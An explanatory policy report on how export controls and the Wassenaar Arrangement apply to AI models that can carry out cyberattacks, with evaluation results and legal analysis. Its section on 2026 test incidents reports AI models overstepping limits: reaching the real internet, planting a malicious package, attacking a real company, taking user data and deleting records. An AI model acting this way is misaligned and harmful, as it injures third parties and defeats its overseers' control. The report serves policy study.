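# Export controls and international rules on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks

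## Background: export control, AI cyber offence and what counts as an official response

Export controls are laws that require companies and individuals to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. Governments use them to keep weapons and dual-use items (products with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools and encryption software) away from hostile states and armed groups. In artificial intelligence, the best-known controls so far cover the chips that developers use to train large models.

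In 2026, autonomous cyber offence became a new candidate for control. This is the ability of some frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems with little or no human guidance. Developers can copy these models or rent them out over the internet, and the ability is as useful to a company testing its own defences as to an intruder. To judge from the public record whether export-control regimes, international bodies and allied governments have dealt with its spread, a reader needs to know roughly what the existing rules can cover and what the models can do, and needs a way to grade official action or inaction.

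### How export control works

The US system is a useful example because it is detailed and covers many of the leading AI developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations centre on a control list, which describes each item by its technical features and gives it a classification number. The number and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a licence. An exporter whose product is not on the list can usually ship it without a licence.

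The exceptions come from end-use and end-user rules, which apply based on the purpose or the recipient rather than the product. An ordinary industrial pump may need a licence if the seller knows it is going to a chemical weapons plant. One such US rule covers military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, describes this "is-informed" letter as a confidential written notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chip-making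 equipment to China. It does not publish them, and public restrictions often follow later. Because the department can act quickly and with almost no public notice, a government's published rules may not show its full position.

Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a laboratory in California that shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa has exported the code to India.

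Much then depends on what counts as a "release". According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that the mere possibility of access is not one either, because neither reveals the underlying technology. The regulations also distinguish source code, the instructions a programmer writes and can read, from object code, the version a computer executes. Showing source code to a foreign person can be a deemed export, but giving them object code cannot.

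### Goods, files and remote access

Export law developed around physical goods. A chip crosses the border once, a customs officer can inspect it there, and the seller no longer has it afterwards. Emailing controlled software abroad is as much an export as posting a disk, but no officer sees the transfer, the sender keeps the original, and the recipient can make any number of copies. Licensing can therefore control the software's spread only before the first transfer.

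Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are files of this sort. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot monitor it. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving a foreign person access to weights is probably a release of technology. But the US regulations do not cover software that is already widely disseminated, which makes it difficult to control open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

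Remote access is harder to classify. Most customers of a closed-weight model send requests over the internet through an API, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and by that reasoning an API customer receives no technology. The main counter-argument is that a foreign laboratory can acquire some of the model's abilities without its weights, by sending enough questions and training another model on the answers (distillation). The essay argues that this is unpersuasive as law, because engineers can also work back from object code to source code with effort, yet the deemed-export rule exempts object code.

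The distinction between a model's weights and its answers may matter less for cyber offence than it does in the regulations. Someone who wants to break into a network can use the model's answers without having its weights, so a provider can supply the capability abroad as a service while the controlled weights stay in the country. Unlike an exporter of machine tools, however, an API operator can watch how customers use the product, refuse a request and close an account the same day.

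### The multilateral regimes

Four international regimes coordinate national control lists: the Nuclear Suppliers Group for nuclear items, the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, the Missile Technology Control Regime for missiles and large drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and general dual-use items. All four are political arrangements, not treaties. Participating governments agree on lists and guidelines by consensus, and each government then writes the agreed entries into its own law as it sees fit. A government that fails to do so breaks a political commitment, but the regimes have no court or penalties to enforce it. Exporters are bound only by national law and, in the European Union, by EU law as well.

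Strictly, a "treaty body" is an organ that a treaty sets up to oversee compliance with it, so the term fits few of the institutions that might respond to AI cyber offence. A cybercrime convention can have such a body. The Wassenaar Arrangement is not a treaty body, but it is the export control regime whose subject comes closest, since its list already has entries connected with "intrusion software", its term for a class of hacking tools. A regime of this kind therefore breaks no legal duty if it does not respond, and a new entry on its list would not bind companies until governments adopted it in national rules.

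### What the models can do

The most detailed public measurements come from the AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the UK government. It tests models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden information. It also tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must chain many steps together and recover when one fails.

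An AI model first completed a full attack on one of the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges (simulated networks) in April 2026. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that the same attack would take human specialists about 20 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But the simulated network was small and weakly defended, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

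By December it had a partial answer. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier range, no planted way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report from the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, states that the purpose was to test whether a model can discover and exploit an attack path on its own in such a network. The institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

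Two OpenAI models solved the range without human help, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range and had expected it to last much longer.

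The test conditions limit what this result shows. The institute switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the range had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, was smaller than most corporate networks, and contained no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. The test therefore measured movement through a hardened network much better than entry from outside, and it did not measure the ability to avoid detection. The institute nevertheless regards the result as a lower bound on what these models can do.

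The safeguards already work a little like a private licensing system. OpenAI gives only a smaller group of approved security users access to the version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer cyber requests, and it monitors their use. Access depends on who the customer is and what the work is for, much as it would under an end-user rule, but the company makes the decision.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own risk framework, and the institute says its results support the rating. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The Zero Energy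 result is mainly relevant to the second.

An outside evaluator reported more limited results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on 226 offensive challenges that use real systems. It solved 86 of them (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. This is a large improvement, but the model still failed most of the challenges.

The pace of improvement may matter more to rule-makers than any single score. The institute measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how many hours a human expert would need. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an earlier estimate of 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year. By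 May, newer models had exceeded even that projection. A body that revises its control list once a year would therefore be dealing with noticeably more capable models at each revision.

### Break-ins during testing

In addition to the evidence from simulations, several developers found in 2026 that their models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases involving the company's own models.

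In September, Anthropic published a fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It added a fourth case, from January 2026, and Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another of similar severity. The four incidents involved four Claude models and seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. All four happened because a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside partner had left the internet connection open, although the model had been told in its instructions that it had no access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

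The consequences differed between models. Claude Mythos 5 placed a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then reached a real security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated third-party accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into third parties' systems.

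Anthropic first described these cases as close to operational failures, in which the models mistook the real internet for part of the simulation. It has since withdrawn that interpretation. In its September assessment, the company describes two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and it considers this kind of misalignment unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic was judging its own product, but METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has an agreement to investigate with access to transcripts and staff.

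The UK's AI Security Institute also had an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges sustained action against real people that went beyond the task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

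*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that Google and Meta models also reached real systems over the summer. In most of the cases across the four companies, the means of entry were basic, so the incidents are better evidence of persistence without supervision than of technical brilliance. Export control is also an awkward fit for these incidents, because the models were running in security evaluations and no foreign buyer was involved. A licence governs who may receive an item, and would not have fixed a wrongly connected test environment.

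The evidence on deliberate misuse changed during the autumn. In September observers had not yet seen a rise in cyberattacks to match the warnings. By late November the National Cyber Security Centre was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold API access. It also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. These attacks are therefore much less advanced than what the Astra models did on the range, but they already rely on downloadable weights and resold remote access, the two channels that export rules control least effectively.

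### Grading official responses

Governments and international bodies can respond to such a capability in very different ways, and it helps to put the possible responses in order, from the strongest to the weakest:

1. A binding control on the capability itself, meaning a law or order that applies because of what a model can do in a cyberattack.
2. A binding control on something close to it, such as chips, model weights or hacking tools.
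3. An official statement that names the capability as a matter of concern.
4. A study, a meeting or an evaluation.
5. Nothing on the public record.

The National Cyber Security Centre (2026) gave a recent example of the third step in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, whose title alone names the capability. The Zero Energy test is an evaluation, so it belongs on the fourth step. Its published findings also name the capability, which is the third step, but in mixed cases the stronger act decides the grade.

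Each grade applies to a particular body, not to a whole country. The AI Security Institute, for example, can test a model but cannot refuse an export licence, so its tests are not evidence that British licensing officials have considered the matter. Similarly, an entry agreed in a regime such as the Wassenaar Arrangement binds exporters only through the laws of governments that have adopted it.

A formal flag is a public official act or text that names AI cyber offence as a concern. A control on chips or hacking tools may restrict autonomous cyber offence without containing such a flag, perhaps because its drafters finished work years before a model could attack a network. Such a rule is evidence that the law covers part of the problem, but not that anyone has considered the problem. The rule's date and stated reasons usually show whether its drafters had AI cyber offence in mind.

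### What silence can mean

In the same vocabulary, "silence" means that a body could have raised a formal flag, but its public record contains none. It is easy to read too much into silence, because there are at least four possible explanations besides indifference, and they leave different evidence.

A body may be silent on AI because the matter lies outside its mandate. Its founding documents are the first place to check, followed by its past practice. If it has never dealt with software, or has rejected similar proposals as outside its mandate, its silence reveals little. This explanation is less plausible for a body that already lists hacking tools.

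When an institution that works by consensus takes no action, a member may have blocked it. A single government can keep an item off the control list, and outsiders cannot tell whether that happened or nobody raised the item. The best evidence comes from the members: a leaked or published proposal, a delegation's complaint, or several governments adopting near-identical national controls soon after a meeting that produced no controls. The last is probably the most reliable, since it does not depend on anyone breaking confidence.

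Officials may also have acted in confidence. In the US, for example, is-informed letters are private by design. The order of June 2026 became public when Anthropic announced it, and Bloomberg printed the letter four days later. A company that preferred to comply quietly might have left no public trace. Evidence of confidential action tends to emerge late and indirectly, through company disclosures, court filings or a public rule that makes a private requirement general. Until then, confidential action is hard to distinguish from inaction, and observers should acknowledge that uncertainty.

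The last explanation is that the body has not yet reached the subject. No model had completed one of the UK institute's ranges before April 2026, and the Zero Energy result dates from December, so silence in 2025 shows almost nothing. An agenda item, a working group or a call for evidence would support this explanation. It becomes less likely each time the body completes a full working cycle with the test results public and publishes nothing.

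More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a proposal may stall because one member objects and the others do not consider it urgent, and its sponsors may keep this private. For most bodies, the public record will rule out only one or two of the four explanations.

### Two models for comparison

Rules on AI models differ in what triggers them. Some depend on the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). Others depend on whether the weights are public, how the model ranks against its rivals, or what it can do. Two hypothetical models illustrate these differences. Both can find and exploit unknown flaws in computer systems unaided, so a rule aimed at autonomous cyber offence should treat them as equally important.

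Model A has closed weights. Its developer used 3×10^26 FLOP to train it and sells access to customers abroad through an API. Model B has open weights, took a sixth as much compute to train (5×10^25 FLOP), and ranks seventh on public leaderboards. Such a pair is plausible. Even before the jumps of 2026, the AI Security Institute found in its internal cyber evaluations of 2025 that open-weight models were only 6 to 10 months behind the frontier.

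A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the repealed US rule on model weights, covers A but not B, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 covers both. Leaderboard rank matters for any rule that defines its target by relative standing, because B could fall outside such a rule once a few stronger models appear, even though it would be no less dangerous.

The general principles of export control already give an uneven result. Model A's weights never leave the developer's servers, so its foreign customers only have remote access, which US practice has treated as a service and which the developer can still cut off. Anyone may have downloaded Model B's weights, and nobody can recall them, yet they would probably fall outside the regulations altogether under the US exception for widely disseminated software.

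## The Wassenaar Arrangement: controls on hacking tools and its record on AI

The Wassenaar Arrangement has had hacking tools on its control list since 2013, which makes it the most likely place for an international export rule on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It began in 1996 with 33 states, and its purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and dual-use items. It now has 42 participating states and holds regular discussions with 45 other countries, according to *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), a speech the head of its secretariat gave in August.

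The members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, South Korea and every EU country except Cyprus. Russia and Ukraine are also members. China and Israel are not, so a new entry on the list would not commit them.

*Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the plenary as the governing body. Representatives of all the members meet there, normally in Vienna each December. Its decisions need consensus, and members can be slow to adopt them nationally. The United States took more than eight years to adopt the entries on hacking tools.

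### The 2013 entries and the failed US draft

In December 2013 the plenary added several entries based on the new term "intrusion software". They covered systems and software specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" such software, and the technology needed to develop intrusion software. The plenary also added equipment for monitoring internet traffic.

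*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015) is the draft rule with which BIS tried to bring these entries into US law. The draft, published on 20 May 2015, would have required exporters to get a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS would normally have refused licences for items with rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. BIS also stated that the entries covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities and penetration testing products, which companies use to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them.

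Security researchers objected because their ordinary work could count as exporting. A researcher in Texas who emailed unpublished research on how to exploit a flaw to a colleague in Berlin would have needed a licence, and so might one who shared it with a foreign colleague at the next desk. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments. According to its *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters argued that the entries covered far more than their drafters had intended, that licensing would burden legitimate security business, and that the control on technology could cripple research.

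BIS dropped the draft, and the United States renegotiated the text with the other members in 2016 and 2017. The December 2017 plenary made three changes. It replaced "operation" and "communication with" with the narrower "command and control", to focus the entries on tools with malicious uses. It exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, and software that only delivers authorised updates, since an ordinary updater also installs code on other people's machines.

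The new US rule followed on 21 October 2021. BIS set it to take effect in January 2022, then postponed it to 7 March. The rule added the entries to the US control list as 4A005, 4D004 and 4E001.c. It also created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows exports of these items to most countries without a licence. ACE generally excludes government customers in countries that the United States treats as a concern, such as China and Russia. Private customers there qualify only in certain cases, including vulnerability disclosure. ACE also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

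BIS worried that a seller could add encryption to a controlled hacking tool and export it under the more generous exception for encryption products. The final version, in the Federal Register (2022), therefore applied the same bar on unauthorised use to network penetration tools and automated vulnerability analysis tools under that exception. Some researchers still considered the exemptions too narrow, because researchers often share information about flaws without fixing any particular one. BIS replied that much of this sharing, such as describing attackers' techniques or naming products with vulnerabilities, did not need a licence even without the exemptions.

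Any control-list entry on AI models that find and exploit flaws would face the same objection as the 2013 wording, that defenders use the capability too. In the United States, that wording affected defenders before it had stopped any attackers.

### What the entries cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) contains the revised text. The chair's summaries of the 2024 and 2025 list changes mention no amendments to that text. Five entries are relevant, including one from the separate list of military items.

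| Entry | What it covers | Specific exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software | None |
| 4.D.4 | Software for the same purposes | Tools that only install updates with the system owner's authorisation |
| 4.E.1.a | Technology required to develop, produce or use the items above | Vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response |
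| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software | Vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response |
| ML21.b.5 | Software specially designed or modified for military offensive cyber operations | Disclosure and incident response for non-military defence |

The Wassenaar Arrangement defines intrusion software by two conditions. First, the software must be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", which are techniques for making sure that code runs safely. Second, it must extract data, modify data, or change a program's normal path so that the program carries out instructions from outside. An exploit that defeats a browser's sandbox and then runs the attacker's code meets both conditions.

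Many real intrusions would not involve intrusion software as the Arrangement defines it. An attacker who logs in with a guessed password and copies files, for example, may never use any. This matters for the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real systems during tests, because in most of them the models got in by basic means.

The list also omits intrusion software itself, though it covers the tools that produce, direct and deliver it and the know-how for developing it. The law firm Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* makes the same point about the US rule. A company that sells a platform for planting and controlling spyware on phones needs a licence for the platform, but the spyware on an infected phone is not a listed item.

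### Do the entries reach an AI model?

Entry 4.D.4 covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate intrusion software. The Wassenaar Arrangement list does not define that phrase, so each government decides what it means, and US regulations have their own definition. A model that writes exploits does generate intrusion software, but on an ordinary reading, a developer who trains a model to write prose, answer questions and produce code of every kind has not specially designed it for hacking. The entries depend on what an item is for, so a general-purpose model could reach any score on a cyber range without falling under them.

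The words "or modified" could also cover a general model that a developer has trained further on exploit writing, or one whose refusals the developer has removed so that it will attack a network on request. OpenAI's restricted version of GPT-6.2 is a borderline case. OpenAI changed it to do more offensive work by refusing fewer cyber requests, but for approved security users who test their own defences. A defensive purpose does not automatically exempt a model, since BIS considered in 2015 that the original entries covered penetration testing products. The 2017 text is narrower, though, and a licensing officer could reasonably decide either way.

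It is also unclear whether a model's weights are software. The list defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions. A file of weights is a very large table of numbers that a program reads. A seller who ships the weights with the code that runs them is clearly exporting software, but the weights alone might not qualify.

Model weights might instead be "technology", which the list defines as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. The definition gives "models, formulae, tables" as examples of such information, although its drafters almost certainly had engineering models in mind. For 4.E.1.a, the technology must also be "required", meaning peculiarly responsible for the controlled function, but the weights of a general model are responsible for thousands of functions. Entry 4.E.1.c is looser because it omits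 the word "required", but people have always written exploits without AI, so it is hard to argue that any particular set of weights is necessary. A small add-on file that gives an existing model its skill at writing exploits would be a better candidate.

The list has one entry that sounds like AI, 4.A.4.b, which covers "neural computers". Its technical note mentions weights and interconnections but limits the term to machines whose hardware can change those weights, so the entry does not cover a neural network that runs as software on ordinary chips.

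AI agents are easier to classify. An agent consists of a model and a surrounding program that lets it run commands, store notes and work through many steps. If a company builds that program to scan a target, have the model write an exploit, deliver it and keep control of the machine afterwards, the product fits the wording of 4.D.4 almost exactly. A general coding agent would fall outside 4.D.4, even if a user could direct it to do the same things. The control therefore applies to the surrounding program, which is easier to rebuild than the model. A buyer who cannot get a licence for the agent can rent or download the model and write a new program around it.

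An exploit written by a model is intrusion software, which is not itself a listed item. An explanation of how the exploit works, or the research behind it, could count as technology for developing intrusion software under 4.E.1.c. The controls can therefore cover a model's answer even when they do not cover the model. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure applies to sending that answer to the people responsible for fixing the flaw, but not to someone who wants to use the flaw. These distinctions were already difficult when only people were involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cybersecurity Items EAR FAQs* (2022) address whether a researcher needs permission to disclose an exploit privately to a foreign vendor. When a model produces the exploit for a customer abroad, it is also unclear who the exporter is, since the entries are written for a person or company that knows what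 it is handing over.

Two general exemptions narrow the entries further. The list does not control software "in the public domain", which means software that anyone may pass on without restriction, even if it is copyrighted. A developer who publishes weights openly can rely on this exemption even if the model was built for hacking. The list also exempts software that shops or websites sell to anyone from stock, provided that buyers can install it without much help. This second exemption covers hacking tools but not encryption products. In 2015, BIS proposed removing it for hacking tools in US law.

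ML21.b.5 applies most clearly to military products, such as a model that a contractor adapts for a foreign cyber command to use in attacks. It does not apply if the command subscribes to a general model, because nobody designed or modified that model for military operations.

### What the plenaries have published

None of the entries mentions AI, and the chair's public statements on 2024 and 2025 outcomes do not mention AI, cyberattacks or intrusion software. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for producing metal alloy powders for advanced 3D printing. It also reports clarified entries on submersible vehicles, directed energy weapons and materials for making semiconductors. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updates on lasers, cameras,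 seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights. Both statements attribute the updates to "international security developments, technological change and market trends".

These omissions are weak evidence about what the delegates discussed. Each statement is two pages long and very cautiously worded. Russia and Ukraine are both members, yet neither statement refers to the war between them, beyond a general phrase about arms flows to areas of conflict. The statements could easily have left out a difficult discussion of AI as well.

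The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, the arrangement's 30th anniversary. As of 5 December, no statement of its outcome appears to be public. It is the first plenary since an AI model completed one of the UK's cyber ranges in April 2026, so its statement and the new edition of the list will be much better evidence of how the arrangement is treating such models than anything from earlier years. The secretariat's speech in August did not mention AI or cyber tools, but it was given at a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers conventional weapons.

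### Russia's veto

Russia could also block a proposal on AI. The law firm Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes the arrangement as "effectively stalled" because Russia has vetoed new dual-use listings since 2022. The European Commission (2025) likewise attributes the small number of list changes the regimes made in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. The pandemic had already disrupted the plenary, which, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), did not meet between 2019 and the end of November 2022.

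Wassenaar members still agree on some changes to the control lists. In 2024 all of them, including Russia, agreed to a new dual-use control on technology for metal powders. The chair's statement for 2025 mentions updates and removals but no new control. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, reports that Russia blocked several additions in 2025, while the export control regimes continued to make incremental updates and hold technical discussions. Russia seems to block mainly controls on technologies that Western governments consider strategic, which would probably include frontier AI models.

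A growing number of governments, and the EU, have put items that Russia vetoed on their own control lists. Member states told the Commission in May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The resulting controls give outsiders an indirect view of what the members discussed in private. According to Pillsbury, the EU's controls include quantum technologies, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and 3D printing. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that a further update in September 2026 added more chipmaking tools and advanced chips. Neither Pillsbury nor The Brussels Times mentions AI models or new controls on hacking tools.

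If Russia had blocked a proposal on AI models before 2026, the proposal would probably have surfaced in the same way. None has, which is a reason to doubt that a well-supported proposal existed. This reasoning doesn't yet apply to 2026, because the September update follows the regimes' 2025 decisions. A proposal that failed this December might not appear on an EU list until late 2027, though individual governments could act sooner.

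### The Australia Group's sentence on AI

The public record of the Australia Group, the regime for chemical and biological items, contains slightly more about AI than that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, even though Wassenaar lists computers and hacking tools. The Australia Group (2026) statement after its June plenary in Paris reports that participants discussed emerging technology including artificial intelligence "and noted both its benefits and risks". Despite a year of rapid progress in AI, that sentence is almost identical to the one in the Australia Group (2025) statement.

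The sentence links AI to chemical and biological weapons and does not mention cyberattacks. An outside speaker at the 2025 meeting did address "cyber-biosecurity" threats, but that subject concerns the security of biological research and industry. On the five-step scale, the Australia Group therefore counts as having discussed AI in general but not as having formally flagged AI cyber offence.

Russia does not participate in the Australia Group, whose 2026 statement criticises Russian conduct and condemns the use of riot control agents against Ukraine. The statement is longer and franker than anything the Wassenaar plenary has published in recent years. So the two regimes may differ on AI more because of who has to approve the text than because of how much attention their experts have given the subject.

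### Why the Wassenaar record is silent

The entries on intrusion software belong on the second step of the five-step scale because they control something close to AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and they become binding through national law. They do not formally flag AI. Their drafters finished the main text in 2013 and revised it in 2017, years before an AI model could attack a network.

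The Wassenaar Arrangement already controls hacking tools and military cyber software, and its members have renegotiated those entries when the wording caused trouble. They could add a note on AI models without changing the founding documents, so a limited mandate does not explain the lack of newer controls.

Confidential discussion is quite possible, since the members exchange information in private and have been reviewing both lists systematically. But a private understanding could not work as a shared control the way the arrangement's published lists do, because exporters can comply only with rules they know about.

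A Russian veto is a good explanation for the missing entries on quantum computers and chipmaking tools, because there is clear evidence of blocked proposals. There is no such evidence for AI models. The veto may still have discouraged governments from proposing controls on them, since a delegation that expects to spend a year in Vienna on a proposal that will be blocked has good reason to go straight to its allies. Outsiders could not tell this apart from a lack of interest.

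The best explanation for the absence of AI from the statements and lists up to 2025 is that the members had not yet reached the subject. Their December 2025 plenary took place four months before the first model completed a UK cyber range. That explanation will be weaker if the 2026 statement and list also contain nothing on AI, because the members will have had the test results for most of a working year. Even a prompt decision would take time to apply to exporters. The first intrusion software entries took from December 2013 to March 2022 to become enforceable US law, although most of that delay occurred because the wording had to be renegotiated.

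### Models A and B under the entries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports ACE Flowchart* lists questions that exporters can use to decide whether they have a controlled cybersecurity item. The first is whether the item is specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software. The answer is probably no for both Model A and Model B if their developers built them for general use. Later questions cover internet surveillance equipment, software or technology for making controlled items, and technology for developing intrusion software. Only the last of these might apply to the weights of either model, and the argument that it does is weak.

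The result changes only if someone specialises the models. If A's developer trained a version for breaking into networks and shipped it, with the code to run it, to a customer abroad, that version would fall under 4.D.4, or under ML21.b.5 if the developer had adapted it for a military's attacks. If the developer instead kept that version on its own servers and sold access through an API, no software would leave the country, and the list has no entry for remote use of a controlled tool.

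Anyone can download Model B's weights and train it for intrusion. A group that did this and sold the result privately to a foreign buyer would need a licence under 4.D.4. If it posted the same files on a public website for anyone to copy, it would not need a licence, because the exemption for public-domain software would apply.

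## The US rule on model weights, from the AI Diffusion Rule to its repeal

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It added the weights of general-purpose AI models to the US export control list, a step the Wassenaar members had not taken together. The law firm Cleary describes the rule's restrictions on weights as the first of their kind. The rule also required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close partners and small orders. BIS never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

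### The entry for model weights

The new entry, 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS defined parameters as any values a model learns in training and classified them as technology. This settled for US purposes whether weights are software, technology or neither, a question the Wassenaar list leaves open.

Developers had to count the operations used in all of a model's training, from the first run to later fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and prepare data. BIS gave an example for a simple network with N parameters. Each training example takes about 2N operations to compute the network's answer and another 4N to correct the weights, so D examples take about 6ND. By that formula, a model with one trillion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion examples (6 × 10^12 × 1.7×10^13 = 1.02×10^26).

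Distillation would have made this count easy to evade, so BIS added a rule for models trained with more than 10% of their operations on unpublished data from a single other model. Their developers had to include the operations that generated the data and, if the other model's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train it. For example, if a laboratory trained a new model with 3×10^25 operations, a fifth of them on answers from a closed model trained with 2×10^26, the new model's total would have been more than 2.3×10^26, well over the threshold.

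The entry also applied to models trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. A London company that trained a model on such chips would have needed US permission to send the model's weights to a customer in Brazil.

### Partners, open weights and remote use

BIS named 18 partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members, for which it would normally have approved licences. Under a licence exception, many exporters would not have had to apply. BIS would normally have refused licences for every other destination.

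The exception depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where the weights were going. A Polish company would probably have failed to get a licence, because Poland was not among the 18 partner countries. An American developer could still have stored its own weights in Warsaw, or anywhere else except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, if it followed BIS's security requirements. The deemed-export rule also exempted employees of companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner country, so a Californian laboratory could have shown its weights to an Indian engineer on its staff without a licence.

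The entry did not cover open-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also decided that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now", partly because small research groups use them to study defences against cyberattacks. If someone trained an open model further and kept the result private, it was also exempt as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5×10^25 operations or 25% of another figure that changed over time, whichever was higher. The preamble gave the first number as 2×10^25 instead.

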